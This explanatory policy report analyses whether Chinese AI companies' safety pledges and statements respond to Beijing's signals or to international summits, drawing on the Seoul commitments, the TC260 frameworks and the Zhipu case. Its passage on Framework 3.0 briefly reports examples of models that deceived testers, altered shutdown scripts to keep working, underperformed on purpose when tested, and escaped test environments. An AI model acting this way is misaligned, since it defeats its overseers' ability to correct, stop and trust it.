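# What drives Chinese AI companies' safety statements: international summits or signals from Beijing?

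## What are the two explanations, and what would each predict?

Since about 2023, Chinese AI companies have talked publicly about the dangers of their technology. Many have signed pledges to test their models for serious risks, and some have written about those risks in technical reports and share prospectuses. In 2026, Zhipu withheld a model's weights (the files that let anyone download and run it) on safety grounds. One explanation is that the companies follow cues from the Communist Party and the state. The other is that they respond to influences from abroad, namely the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the practice of Western laboratories, and foreign investors and customers.

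Two pledges from 2024 show why it is hard to choose between the explanations. In May, at the second summit, in Seoul, sixteen organisations made promises about their most advanced models. Zhipu is the only Chinese company listed in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese firms before the summit. On 24 December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that closely resembled the Seoul one, in places word for word. Sixteen of them had not joined the Seoul pledge. They may have had no objection to its content and been waiting for a Chinese body to offer it, or Seoul may have set a standard that neither they nor their ministry wanted to be seen falling short of.

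### The companies and the state bodies around them

Nine companies matter most. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are large internet groups that also build AI models, and Huawei makes telecoms equipment and AI chips alongside its models. DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax are younger firms, best known for the models themselves. Eight of the nine signed in December 2024. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is missing from the signatories in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). (The English list takes some decoding: ByteDance appears through its cloud business, Volcano Engine, MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu", and DeepSeek under the mistranslation "DeepQuest".)

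Among state bodies, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the most closely connected to the companies' safety statements. It oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that tests models and helps write standards. It also guides the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), the industry body that organised the December pledge. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, writes the rules on what AI services may show the public. TC260, a standards committee, publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. All of these bodies take their general direction from the Party leadership.

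### What counts as a safety statement

A safety statement is any public text or remark in which a company names risks from its AI or promises to limit them. These statements differ a lot in who writes them and how much a company gives up by making them, so some are better evidence of motive than others.

A company gives up little by signing a pledge. The organiser supplies the words and neither of the 2024 pledges is binding, so a signature shows mainly that the company was willing to appear on the list. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul text had fulfilled it as of October 2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

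A model report, the technical document that accompanies a new model, is more revealing, because the company's own staff choose what to put in it and whose methods to copy. Lawyers draft a prospectus, which a company files before it sells shares to the public, and securities rules require the company to list whatever might hurt investors. A warning about AI risk in a prospectus may therefore have more to do with liability than with what the company believes.

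Speeches and interviews are usually weak evidence, since executives improvise. One interview answer from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, is a bit stronger because Huawei later adopted it as a company text. In September 2026 Xu told reporters that Chinese AI was not yet powerful enough for its makers to see frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most capable models (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks*, 2026). Huawei published the exchange itself on 5 October, as the technology news site IT之家 reported in *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026).

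Actions also belong on the list when a company gives safety as the reason for them. In August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, and at first released it only to trusted partners, according to a Wired article, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Zhipu became known for free downloads, so it loses users and attention by holding a model back, which makes the decision harder to dismiss as talk. But firms also delay releases because they are short of computing power or want to sell access first.

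### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security, and it appears in nearly every statement at issue. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates it as "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning unclear.

*Anquan* can refer to very different concerns. The CAC's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Sheehan explains were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. In January 2025, TC260 circulated a draft plan for AI standards that included a guide to *anquan* guardrails. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the concern in that guide was loss of control (失控), meaning AI systems that act in ways people cannot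 stop or correct. So a company that reports *anquan* testing may have checked whether its chatbot discusses forbidden topics or whether its model can escape supervision, and readers can't tell which from the word alone.

The surrounding words do little to show whether 安全 means safety or security. Chinese leaders have long asked that AI be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan read earlier uses of that phrase as being more about national control over the technology than technical control over a machine. Official English can be just as imprecise. In July 2025 CAICT and several partners released an expanded version of the pledge, the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), whose English title translates the single word 安全 as "Security and Safety". The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the vocabulary fuzzy everywhere and warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe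 AI also differ fundamentally.

It makes sense to sort statements by the harm they name and ignore their labels. Promises about content control do little to distinguish the two explanations, because Chinese regulation already requires them. The statements worth testing are about severe risks: AI helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI.

### How each explanation works

In the domestic-signal explanation, Party leaders or a ministry first name a risk in a speech, plan or standard. Bodies such as CAICT and AIIA then turn that concern into something a company can act on, such as a pledge, questionnaire or test. Managers conclude that officials now want companies to talk about the risk, or will at least tolerate it, and the company changes its public texts. On this account, the company would have stayed silent or spoken later without the official signal.

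Under the international-exposure explanation, a summit, a Western laboratory or a group of investors first creates an expectation that companies will make safety statements, often with a template and a date. A Chinese company that sells abroad, raises money abroad or wants foreign researchers to take it seriously finds that staying silent hurts its business or reputation, so it copies the template. This explanation requires only that Chinese officials not interfere.

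The domestic explanation is also ambiguous, because a signal from Beijing can either require companies to speak or make it safe for them to do so. A requirement need not be a law. Concordia AI reports that after the December 2024 pledge, CAICT asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. A company that depends on the ministry's goodwill has good reason to reply. It may also expect voluntary promises to become binding rules, since that has happened before. Singer notes that recommendations by AIIA working groups and an industry pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

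Permission is harder to observe. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes how it works for academics. Savvy people avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and sometimes a prominent figure repeats a message on instruction. But experts have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not settled its view. Company heads probably have less. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American ones to shape public debate, and that academics fill much of that space. For executives, a political leader's speech that mentions loss of control may matter chiefly because it makes the subject safer to raise.

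These mechanisms should produce different patterns. If officials require companies to talk about safety, many should do so at once, in nearly identical terms, including some that had shown no interest before. If officials only permit it, the companies that already cared should speak first, in their own words, and others may never follow. Permission would also allow foreign ideas to have an influence. A founder might read American safety policies for two years and mention them in public only after a Party newspaper has raised the same risk. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the founder would be drawing on American ideas but waiting for a signal from Beijing to voice them.

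### Five predictions

The explanations differ on five points that outsiders can check.

| | If domestic signals drive statements | If international exposure drives them |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They follow Party and ministry texts, or meet deadlines that state bodies set | They cluster before summits and share sales, or soon after Western laboratories publish |
| Wording | Official formulas such as "people-centered" and "AI for good" | Seoul or laboratory terms: risk thresholds, promises not to deploy |
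| First speakers | Firms close to the ministries, including state-owned ones | Firms with foreign customers, investors or research ties |
| Language and audience | Chinese, for officials and the domestic public | English, for foreign developers, buyers and governments |
| Conflict between the two | Firms repeat the official line or go quiet | Firms keep their safety language, at least abroad |

Wording is most useful as evidence of influence when it is distinctive. Both 2024 pledges mention red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, but the term was already too common to prove where a company got it. The Seoul text also has signatories define thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme, promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Chinese pledge has no such promise, so a Chinese company that wrote one into its own policy would probably have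 taken it from abroad. However, Western ideas also reach Chinese companies through official channels. Concordia AI reports that researchers at a state-backed laboratory quoted AI warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian-based Turing Award winner, in a commentary on TC260's framework for a government-supervised journal. An engineer could learn Hinton's argument there without consulting a foreign source.

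Zhipu's early record fits what the international explanation predicts about which companies speak first. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement on red lines for AI development with Chinese and Western scientists in March 2024, and the company signed the safety commitments at the Seoul summit two months later.

The language of a statement is a fair clue to its audience. Logogram argues that Chinese scientists' warnings are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since most of the sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences. The same reasoning applies to companies, within limits, because state bodies address foreigners too. CAICT and its partners launched the 2025 version of the pledge at a Shanghai conference session attended by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and the announcement mentions praise from international colleagues.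 The 2024 text already describes such promises as "key to earning the trust of the global community". An English version may therefore reflect the state's diplomacy as much as a company's hopes of foreign sales.

### Why one event rarely settles the matter

Most single events fit both explanations, partly because the Chinese state takes part in the international process. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, about two weeks after launching its own Global AI Governance Initiative. In Singer's view, China often prepares in this way to align with an international effort, first starting a domestic project in the Party's own vocabulary so that the idea has Chinese roots. If Singer is right, a summit can cause an official signal, and a company that obeys the signal is also responding indirectly to the summit.

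Timing also makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, because official texts and international meetings are so frequent that almost any statement will fall shortly after one and shortly before another. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined the Seoul list on 7 February 2025. That could reflect pressure from the Paris summit, which was about to open, or a response to one of China's seven top leaders, who had warned about unrestrained AI competition at Davos only 17 days earlier. Zhang Peng's signature is similarly ambiguous, since it came five months after Xi Jinping's governance initiative had endorsed keeping AI under human control.

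Domestic and foreign influence overlap most clearly in CAICT's request to the signatories of the December pledge. CAICT, a think tank under a Chinese ministry, set the deadline and pointed the companies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which explain how those American laboratories handle dangerous capabilities. A company that replied in Anthropic's terms would have been both obeying Beijing and imitating an American laboratory.

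Better evidence comes from cases where one influence is present and the other absent, but clear cases are rare. If a company discusses a severe risk before any Chinese official text has named it, that counts against the domestic explanation, especially the version in which officials require companies to speak. If companies ignore a summit until a ministry takes up its theme, that counts against the international explanation. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Even this warning isn't a good test of how companies respond to a purely domestic signal, because three days later Xi met Donald Trump, who then announced that the two had agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

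Comparing companies with one another avoids some of this problem. All nine can read the same Party documents on the same day, but they differ in how much they depend on foreign money and customers. If their safety language varies with that dependence, foreign exposure probably matters. If they all change together, a domestic cause is more likely. However, a company's absence from a set of commitments is evidence only if it had the chance to sign. Elmgren and colleagues treat DeepSeek's absence from the July 2025 round as notable, but a reader's comment under their article objects that companies had not yet signed the new text because it was a plan for future work.

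The most useful test is a case where the two influences openly conflict, because the explanations then predict opposite responses. Such a conflict arose in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development and tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found much of the wider Chinese technology and policy community sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it outright. Xu's remarks at Huawei, made the same week, do not fit neatly with either explanation. He wanted Chinese developers to speed up, which suits official priorities, but he also conceded that they might come to share the American laboratories' worries once their models were as strong. The ministry had made no such concession.

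## What has Beijing signalled about AI risk, and how do its signals reach companies?

Chinese officials have said since 2021 that AI should stay under human control, but for years they said little about how people might lose that control. The phrase first appeared in ethical norms written by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Xi Jinping used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Sheehan notes that this gave one ministry's advice the backing of the top leadership. More specific warnings followed, about terrorists getting weapons knowledge from AI and about models that deceive the people testing them, but most came from bodies with much less authority than Xi.

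The table below lists the main signals in order. Sheehan quotes the 2023 initiative and the Party's official English version of the Third Plenum decision. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* summarises Framework 1.0, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes from Framework 2.0. Two of the signals come from study sessions of the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top Party leaders. It meets in private, so outsiders see only official summaries.

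| Date | Signal | Who stands behind it | What it says about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Central Committee | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Biased data, leaks and misuse; in extreme scenarios, self-aware AI beyond human control |
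| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Xi | AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | Extremists could gain weapons knowledge; humans must keep "final decision-making authority" |
| January 2026 | Politburo study session on future technologies | Xi | A warning about losing control of new technologies in general |
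| July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference | Xi | "forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260, guided by the CAC | AI that improves itself, models that deceive testers, agents that launch cyberattacks |

### How much authority each signal carries

Signals from Xi and the Party's Central Committee rank highest. No ministry or company can openly contradict them, but they are short and general. Ministries and regulators come next and have direct power over companies. The CAC, for instance, can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. Standards committees and think tanks rank lowest. They can't give companies orders, but they write the detailed lists of risks and tests that engineers can use.

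The signals with the most authority tend to have the least detail. Framework 3.0 describes dozens of separate risks, while Xi's July speech deals with loss of control in part of one sentence. A company that wants to know what Xi meant has to look to lower-level official bodies, which have given different answers. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. By September 2026 the CAC was flagging loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, Concordia AI reported. That month the minister of state security published an essay on six principal risks from AI. One of the six was a threat to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US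 calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

Lower bodies copy the leaders' words quickly. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out less than nine weeks after Xi's speech and takes its opening sentence from the speech. The framework's principle on preventing loss of control repeats word for word what Xi said about building systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi had been asking for such systems since the April 2025 study session.

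Terms also pass from standards committees up to China's leaders. In July Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), as TC260 had already done when classifying risks in Framework 2.0. A company with staff on the committee would have known those terms well before Xi used them.

### What the Third Plenum clause covers

The Central Committee sets economic and social policy at its Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years. The 2024 plenum's decision has only one clause on AI safety. The official English version uses the phrase "oversight systems", but Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a promise of rules. Neither version specifies what the rules would guard against.

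The clause's placement is the best clue to its meaning. It appears in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief and emergency response, and it follows items on food and drug safety and on biosecurity. Sheehan infers that the leadership had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to epidemics or industrial disasters. He also rules out censorship as the subject, because the decision covers content from generative AI in a separate section.

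The second inference is safer. The items around the clause suggest how much harm the drafters feared, but they are much weaker evidence of how the drafters thought AI would cause it. A cyberattack on a power grid would also be a public emergency, and the item directly before AI safety is about strengthening cybersecurity. Official commentary was also inconclusive. An explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety and called for research on "frontier safety technology" for large models.

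Companies could tell from the clause that regulation was coming, but not what it would cover. Most of it has still not arrived. AI Safety in China found in 2025 that legislative plans showed no rush to pass an AI law. Lawmakers later added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China judged it to be mainly a policy signal that placed no new binding duties on developers.

### What Xi said in July 2026

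Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there in person. Near the end of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said that as AI advances, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

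Arcesati doubts that the phrase means what Western safety researchers mean by it, since Chinese policy has long used "controllable" loosely. An essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech treated preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI as part of human control. Arcesati sees one hint of a more technical worry in Xi's mention of "inherent" risks, which might refer to flaws in how models are built. This hint is weak because TC260's classification of "inherent" risks includes made-up answers and badly labelled training data as well as models that disobey, so Xi may have just been using the standard headings.

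The English summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the loss-of-control sentence. The ministry also cut most of the surrounding passage, so it was probably saving space. Still, anyone relying on the summary would have seen only the older formula about keeping AI "always under human control".

The speech matters more for who gave the warning than for what it added. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, observes in the DigiChina collection that leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it in passing, whereas Xi gave AI risks a prominent place. After July 2026, an executive who mentioned loss of control could cite Xi's own words, whereas previously the highest-ranking text available was the more general promise of human control.

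### What changed between Frameworks 1.0 and 3.0

TC260 has published three versions of its framework, one each September, during a national cybersecurity week run by the CAC. None is binding. Geopolitechs compares the first to a declaration of principles and the second to an instruction manual.

Framework 2.0 was the first to discuss severe risks at any length. It warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of their training data. It suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to stop an AI system that had escaped control. Sheehan and Singer describe it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, although it did little more about them than call for better assessment.

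The official English text of that version uses "loss of control" in two senses: AI escaping human control, and weapons knowledge spreading to people who should not have it. A company that copied the phrase could have meant either.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework was aimed mainly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They point out that officials released Framework 2.0 at the domestic cybersecurity week and took a different, vaguer initiative to the United Nations the week after. Framework 1.0 had also led directly to work on Chinese standards. TC260 published the first two versions in English as well as Chinese, which might mean they were intended for foreign governments. But if Sheehan and Singer are right, the framework is a domestic signal, and companies had good reason to read it as one.

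Framework 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it with two bodies close to the CAC, other research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. It also says that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The principles that follow call for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险).

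TC260 describes model misbehaviour in unusually concrete terms. It warns that a model may deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In a box, it gives examples from what it calls industry reports: models that altered shutdown scripts so they could keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The examples don't identify the models or their developers.

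The largest addition concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by using other software. Agents have their own risk category and a separate appendix on managing them. The cybersecurity part describes an agent that is given a legitimate task and starts an attack nobody asked for. There is also a section on robots, because a software error can injure someone in a factory or a hospital.

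But Framework 3.0 still covers *anquan* in the broad sense. Alongside deception and self-improvement, it lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply-chain risk. A company could claim to follow the framework while working only on data leaks or its supply of chips.

Compliance also remains loose. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, a researcher at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system that combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre acknowledged that routine testing of guardrails and of tainted training data was still incomplete. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a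 benchmark when supervising companies. Sensible compliance departments would probably prepare for that in advance.

### The channels from the state to a company

**Model filing** is the only channel that clearly compels companies to act. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or similar service to the Chinese public has generally had to carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. But filing has conveyed little about severe risks. Sheehan and Singer describe controlling politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that people in companies had a similar focus: filing requirements, content compliance and American chip restrictions.

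Writing for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's July speech to lead to more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter rules on what companies may publish. If the CAC made such tests a condition of filing, companies would have to address dangerous capabilities whether or not they cared about them.

**Seats on standards groups** carry Beijing's signals to companies more slowly. TC260 has a working group for AI safety, and its meeting in Shanghai in May 2026 drew more than 350 representatives from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, but the standards the group writes may later become mandatory. TC260's draft standards plan of January 2025 was meant to put Framework 1.0 into practice, and standards for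 labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after Framework 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

A seat gives a company early notice and some say over the text. Alibaba and Huawei, for example, appear in the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0. This slightly complicates the view that signals from Beijing drive companies' safety statements, because a company that later echoes the framework may be repeating something its own staff suggested.

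AI Safety in China reported that China's first national standards on AI security also dealt with current harms and left out frontier risks. TC260 went a bit further in a 90-page report on agents, summarised in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the report's 11 threats are practical ones, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on what agents may do by themselves and ways for people to step in.

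**CAICT testing** puts pressure on companies without legal force. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the institute invites companies to register for rounds of safety tests. A company can decline, but CAICT belongs to the ministry that oversees its industry. The tests can also cover severe risks. Although CAICT ranked loss of control low in late 2025, it also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. A developer that fails such a test has a reason to discuss cyber misuse in its next model report, even if no rule requires it.

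**Industry pledges** are similar. AIIA, which organised the December 2024 commitments, can invite companies and publish the names of those that sign, but it has no power to fine companies that don't.

**Invitations from leaders** have the least formal force, but executives are unlikely to refuse one. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the government's annual work report, and the next month Liang attended Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs. Guests at such meetings learn what leaders care about, and everyone else sees which companies are in favour. Officials also give companies guidance at conferences. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended the one in Shanghai and wrote in the DigiChina collection that officials on stage gave careful guidance that companies "will interpret and may benefit from aligning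 with". Moonshot marked Xi's appearance at the conference with a show of capability, releasing its powerful Kimi K3 model in what DigiChina's editors call a seemingly coordinated launch.

These channels make it hard to argue that the state forced companies to talk about severe risks. The rule with real penalties is mostly about content. Everything that mentions weapons or loss of control reaches companies as advice, an invitation or a test they can decline. The state may still have influenced companies by signalling that such talk was allowed, or through informal pressure, which outsiders can rarely see.

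### How companies read the opposite signal

Companies also hear that they must not slow down. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sheehan takes this as a sign that catching up with the United States remains a top priority. By this logic, a weak AI industry is an *anquan* (safety or security) problem because it would leave China dependent on others. A company can therefore describe almost any technical advance as a contribution to safety.

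The official texts that warn about AI risk also put development first. Xi's first point in July was about innovation and growth and his second was about risk, and he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph that mentions catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and actions, and the 2026 texts do not clearly reverse that order. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

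The two messages may be more compatible than they seem. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, sees tighter rules and a willingness to slow some releases as parts of a decade-long plan to build AI that developing countries will depend on. On that timescale, Beijing can accept delaying a model by a few months, but it has no reason to want the whole industry to stop.

A company's safest response to these signals is probably to name the risks, promise to manage them and keep building. Saying nothing about loss of control breaks no rule, but calling for a general pause would contradict Xi's first point. Executives seem to stay within those limits. Liang at DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that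 they stressed long-term development together with safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

This reading gives the least guidance on open weights. Xi told the Shanghai conference to "encourage open source", and developers have argued that openness helps safety because cybersecurity teams can inspect open models and adapt them for defence, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. Two months later, Framework 3.0 warned that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer can't repair every copy. It also criticised closed models as hard for outsiders to audit. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 in August, between the speech and the framework, when the most recent top-level signal favoured openness. Officials may have advised the company in private, but no public signal had called for it to withhold the weights.

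## Which Chinese companies joined the summit commitments, and what changed afterwards?

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul Commitments: Zhipu in May 2024, then MiniMax and 01.AI in February 2025. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. None of the three appears to have published one. DeepSeek, which never signed, published the nearest Chinese equivalent in December 2026.

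### What Bletchley and Seoul asked for

The Bletchley summit placed few demands on companies. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that gave developers of the most powerful models a special responsibility to test them. It also encouraged developers to explain how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration set no deadline, and no companies signed it. A smaller group of governments and laboratories separately agreed on testing new models before release, but neither China nor any Chinese company took part.

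The Seoul pledge, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, required much more of companies. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework on severe risks. Each company had to explain how it chose its thresholds of intolerable risk, give examples of situations that would cross them, and say what it would do if a model reached one.

Under the commitments, companies should consult "trusted actors" about their thresholds, including their own governments where appropriate, and share with them details too sensitive to publish. A Chinese company could therefore sign and keep Beijing informed. It could even have met part of the pledge by reporting privately to a ministry, which outsiders would not see, although it still had to make the framework itself public.

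The commitments also have a loophole, because they cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models are six months behind OpenAI's could argue that the commitments don't apply to it yet. Huawei's Eric Xu came close to this argument when he said that Chinese AI was too weak to show frontier risks, although Huawei had not signed the commitments.

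Governments also made commitments at Seoul, mostly without China. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names leaders from ten countries and the EU, but none from China. A day later, 27 countries agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China did not sign that statement either.

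Zhipu signed the pledge at the Seoul summit, where the Chinese government signed neither of the main statements, so Beijing probably did not require the signature. Officials may still have been comfortable with it. Singer notes that China often praises Bletchley, and the Seoul organisers presented their pledge as building on Bletchley.

### Who attended and who signed

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists two Chinese companies as confirmed attendees at Bletchley, Alibaba and Tencent, but not Zhipu. It also lists the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

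The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu among the 16 signatories at Seoul, but not Alibaba or Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent had attended the summit six months earlier, while Zhipu had not. If attending a summit made companies more willing to sign, Alibaba and Tencent should have been the most likely of the three to do so. Three companies are too few to prove much, but their choices don't support the idea that attendance led to commitments.

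MLex reports that Alibaba and Tencent, or their affiliates, had invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, which both signed the commitments. A start-up may have had more to gain than Alibaba or Tencent from appearing on a list with Google and OpenAI, and less to lose if officials disliked it.

It isn't clear why the other companies didn't join the Seoul commitments. Singer doesn't name the companies the organisers approached or report their answers, and says only that their absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. If the invitations came late, a large company would have had little time to ask regulators about a document written by two foreign governments.

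The content of the Seoul commitments may also have put companies off. The Chinese pledge of December 2024 put less weight on red lines than the Seoul text did. Singer suggests one reason is that red lines could have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. A company deciding whether to sign in May could have had the same worry, but there is no direct evidence that any did.

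MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments three days before the Paris summit opened, on the same day as two American companies, Nvidia and the start-up Magic. A Chinese policy document would not explain the American companies' timing, so the approaching summit is the most likely reason for the date.

Both Chinese companies had signed the domestic pledge about six weeks earlier, which may have reassured them that officials had no objection to this kind of promise. But the pledge should have reassured all 17 signatories equally, and 14 of them still did not join the Seoul list, so Beijing's permission may have been necessary but was not enough to make a company join.

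Foreign ties might explain part of the difference. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, had been an executive at Google and Microsoft. That fits the prediction that companies with links abroad would sign first, although one founder's career is weak evidence.

### Did Seoul change Zhipu?

Zhipu is the best case for examining whether the summit changed a company or attracted one that already agreed with it. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the scientists' red-lines statement before the company signed the commitments in Seoul.

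Zhang's comment in the UK announcement also sounds like it came from someone already interested in the subject. He wrote about artificial general intelligence and the need to "align AI systems with human values and ethical standards", as Western laboratories do, and used none of the usual official phrases, such as "people-centered" AI. But he was writing for a British press release, and he didn't mention thresholds or a date for publishing a framework.

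If signing the Seoul commitments changed Zhipu's conduct, it should have since behaved differently from similar companies that did not sign. The best comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies, three of them Chinese. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The index describes Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with some work on responding to incidents and on threats from models used inside the company.

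Zhipu, which signed at Seoul, and Alibaba, which did not, received almost the same grades. Zhipu scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, where the maximum is 4.3. Both received a D- for their safety frameworks and an F for risk assessment. DeepSeek scored lower overall, at 0.47. Signing seems to have been associated with more willingness to answer foreigners' questions, but not with much better safety practice.

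The index also criticises Zhipu for "passive deference to regulation", and it uses the same words about Alibaba and DeepSeek. The criticism would suit the domestic-signal explanation, but because the wording is repeated, the reviewers may have been describing Chinese companies in general more than Zhipu in particular.

In July 2026, Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, was still arguing that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). A month later, the company held back GLM-5.3's weights. The Seoul Commitments were meant to produce this kind of decision and make it predictable. But without a published framework, outsiders can't tell whether the model crossed a threshold Zhipu had set in advance or managers decided case by case.

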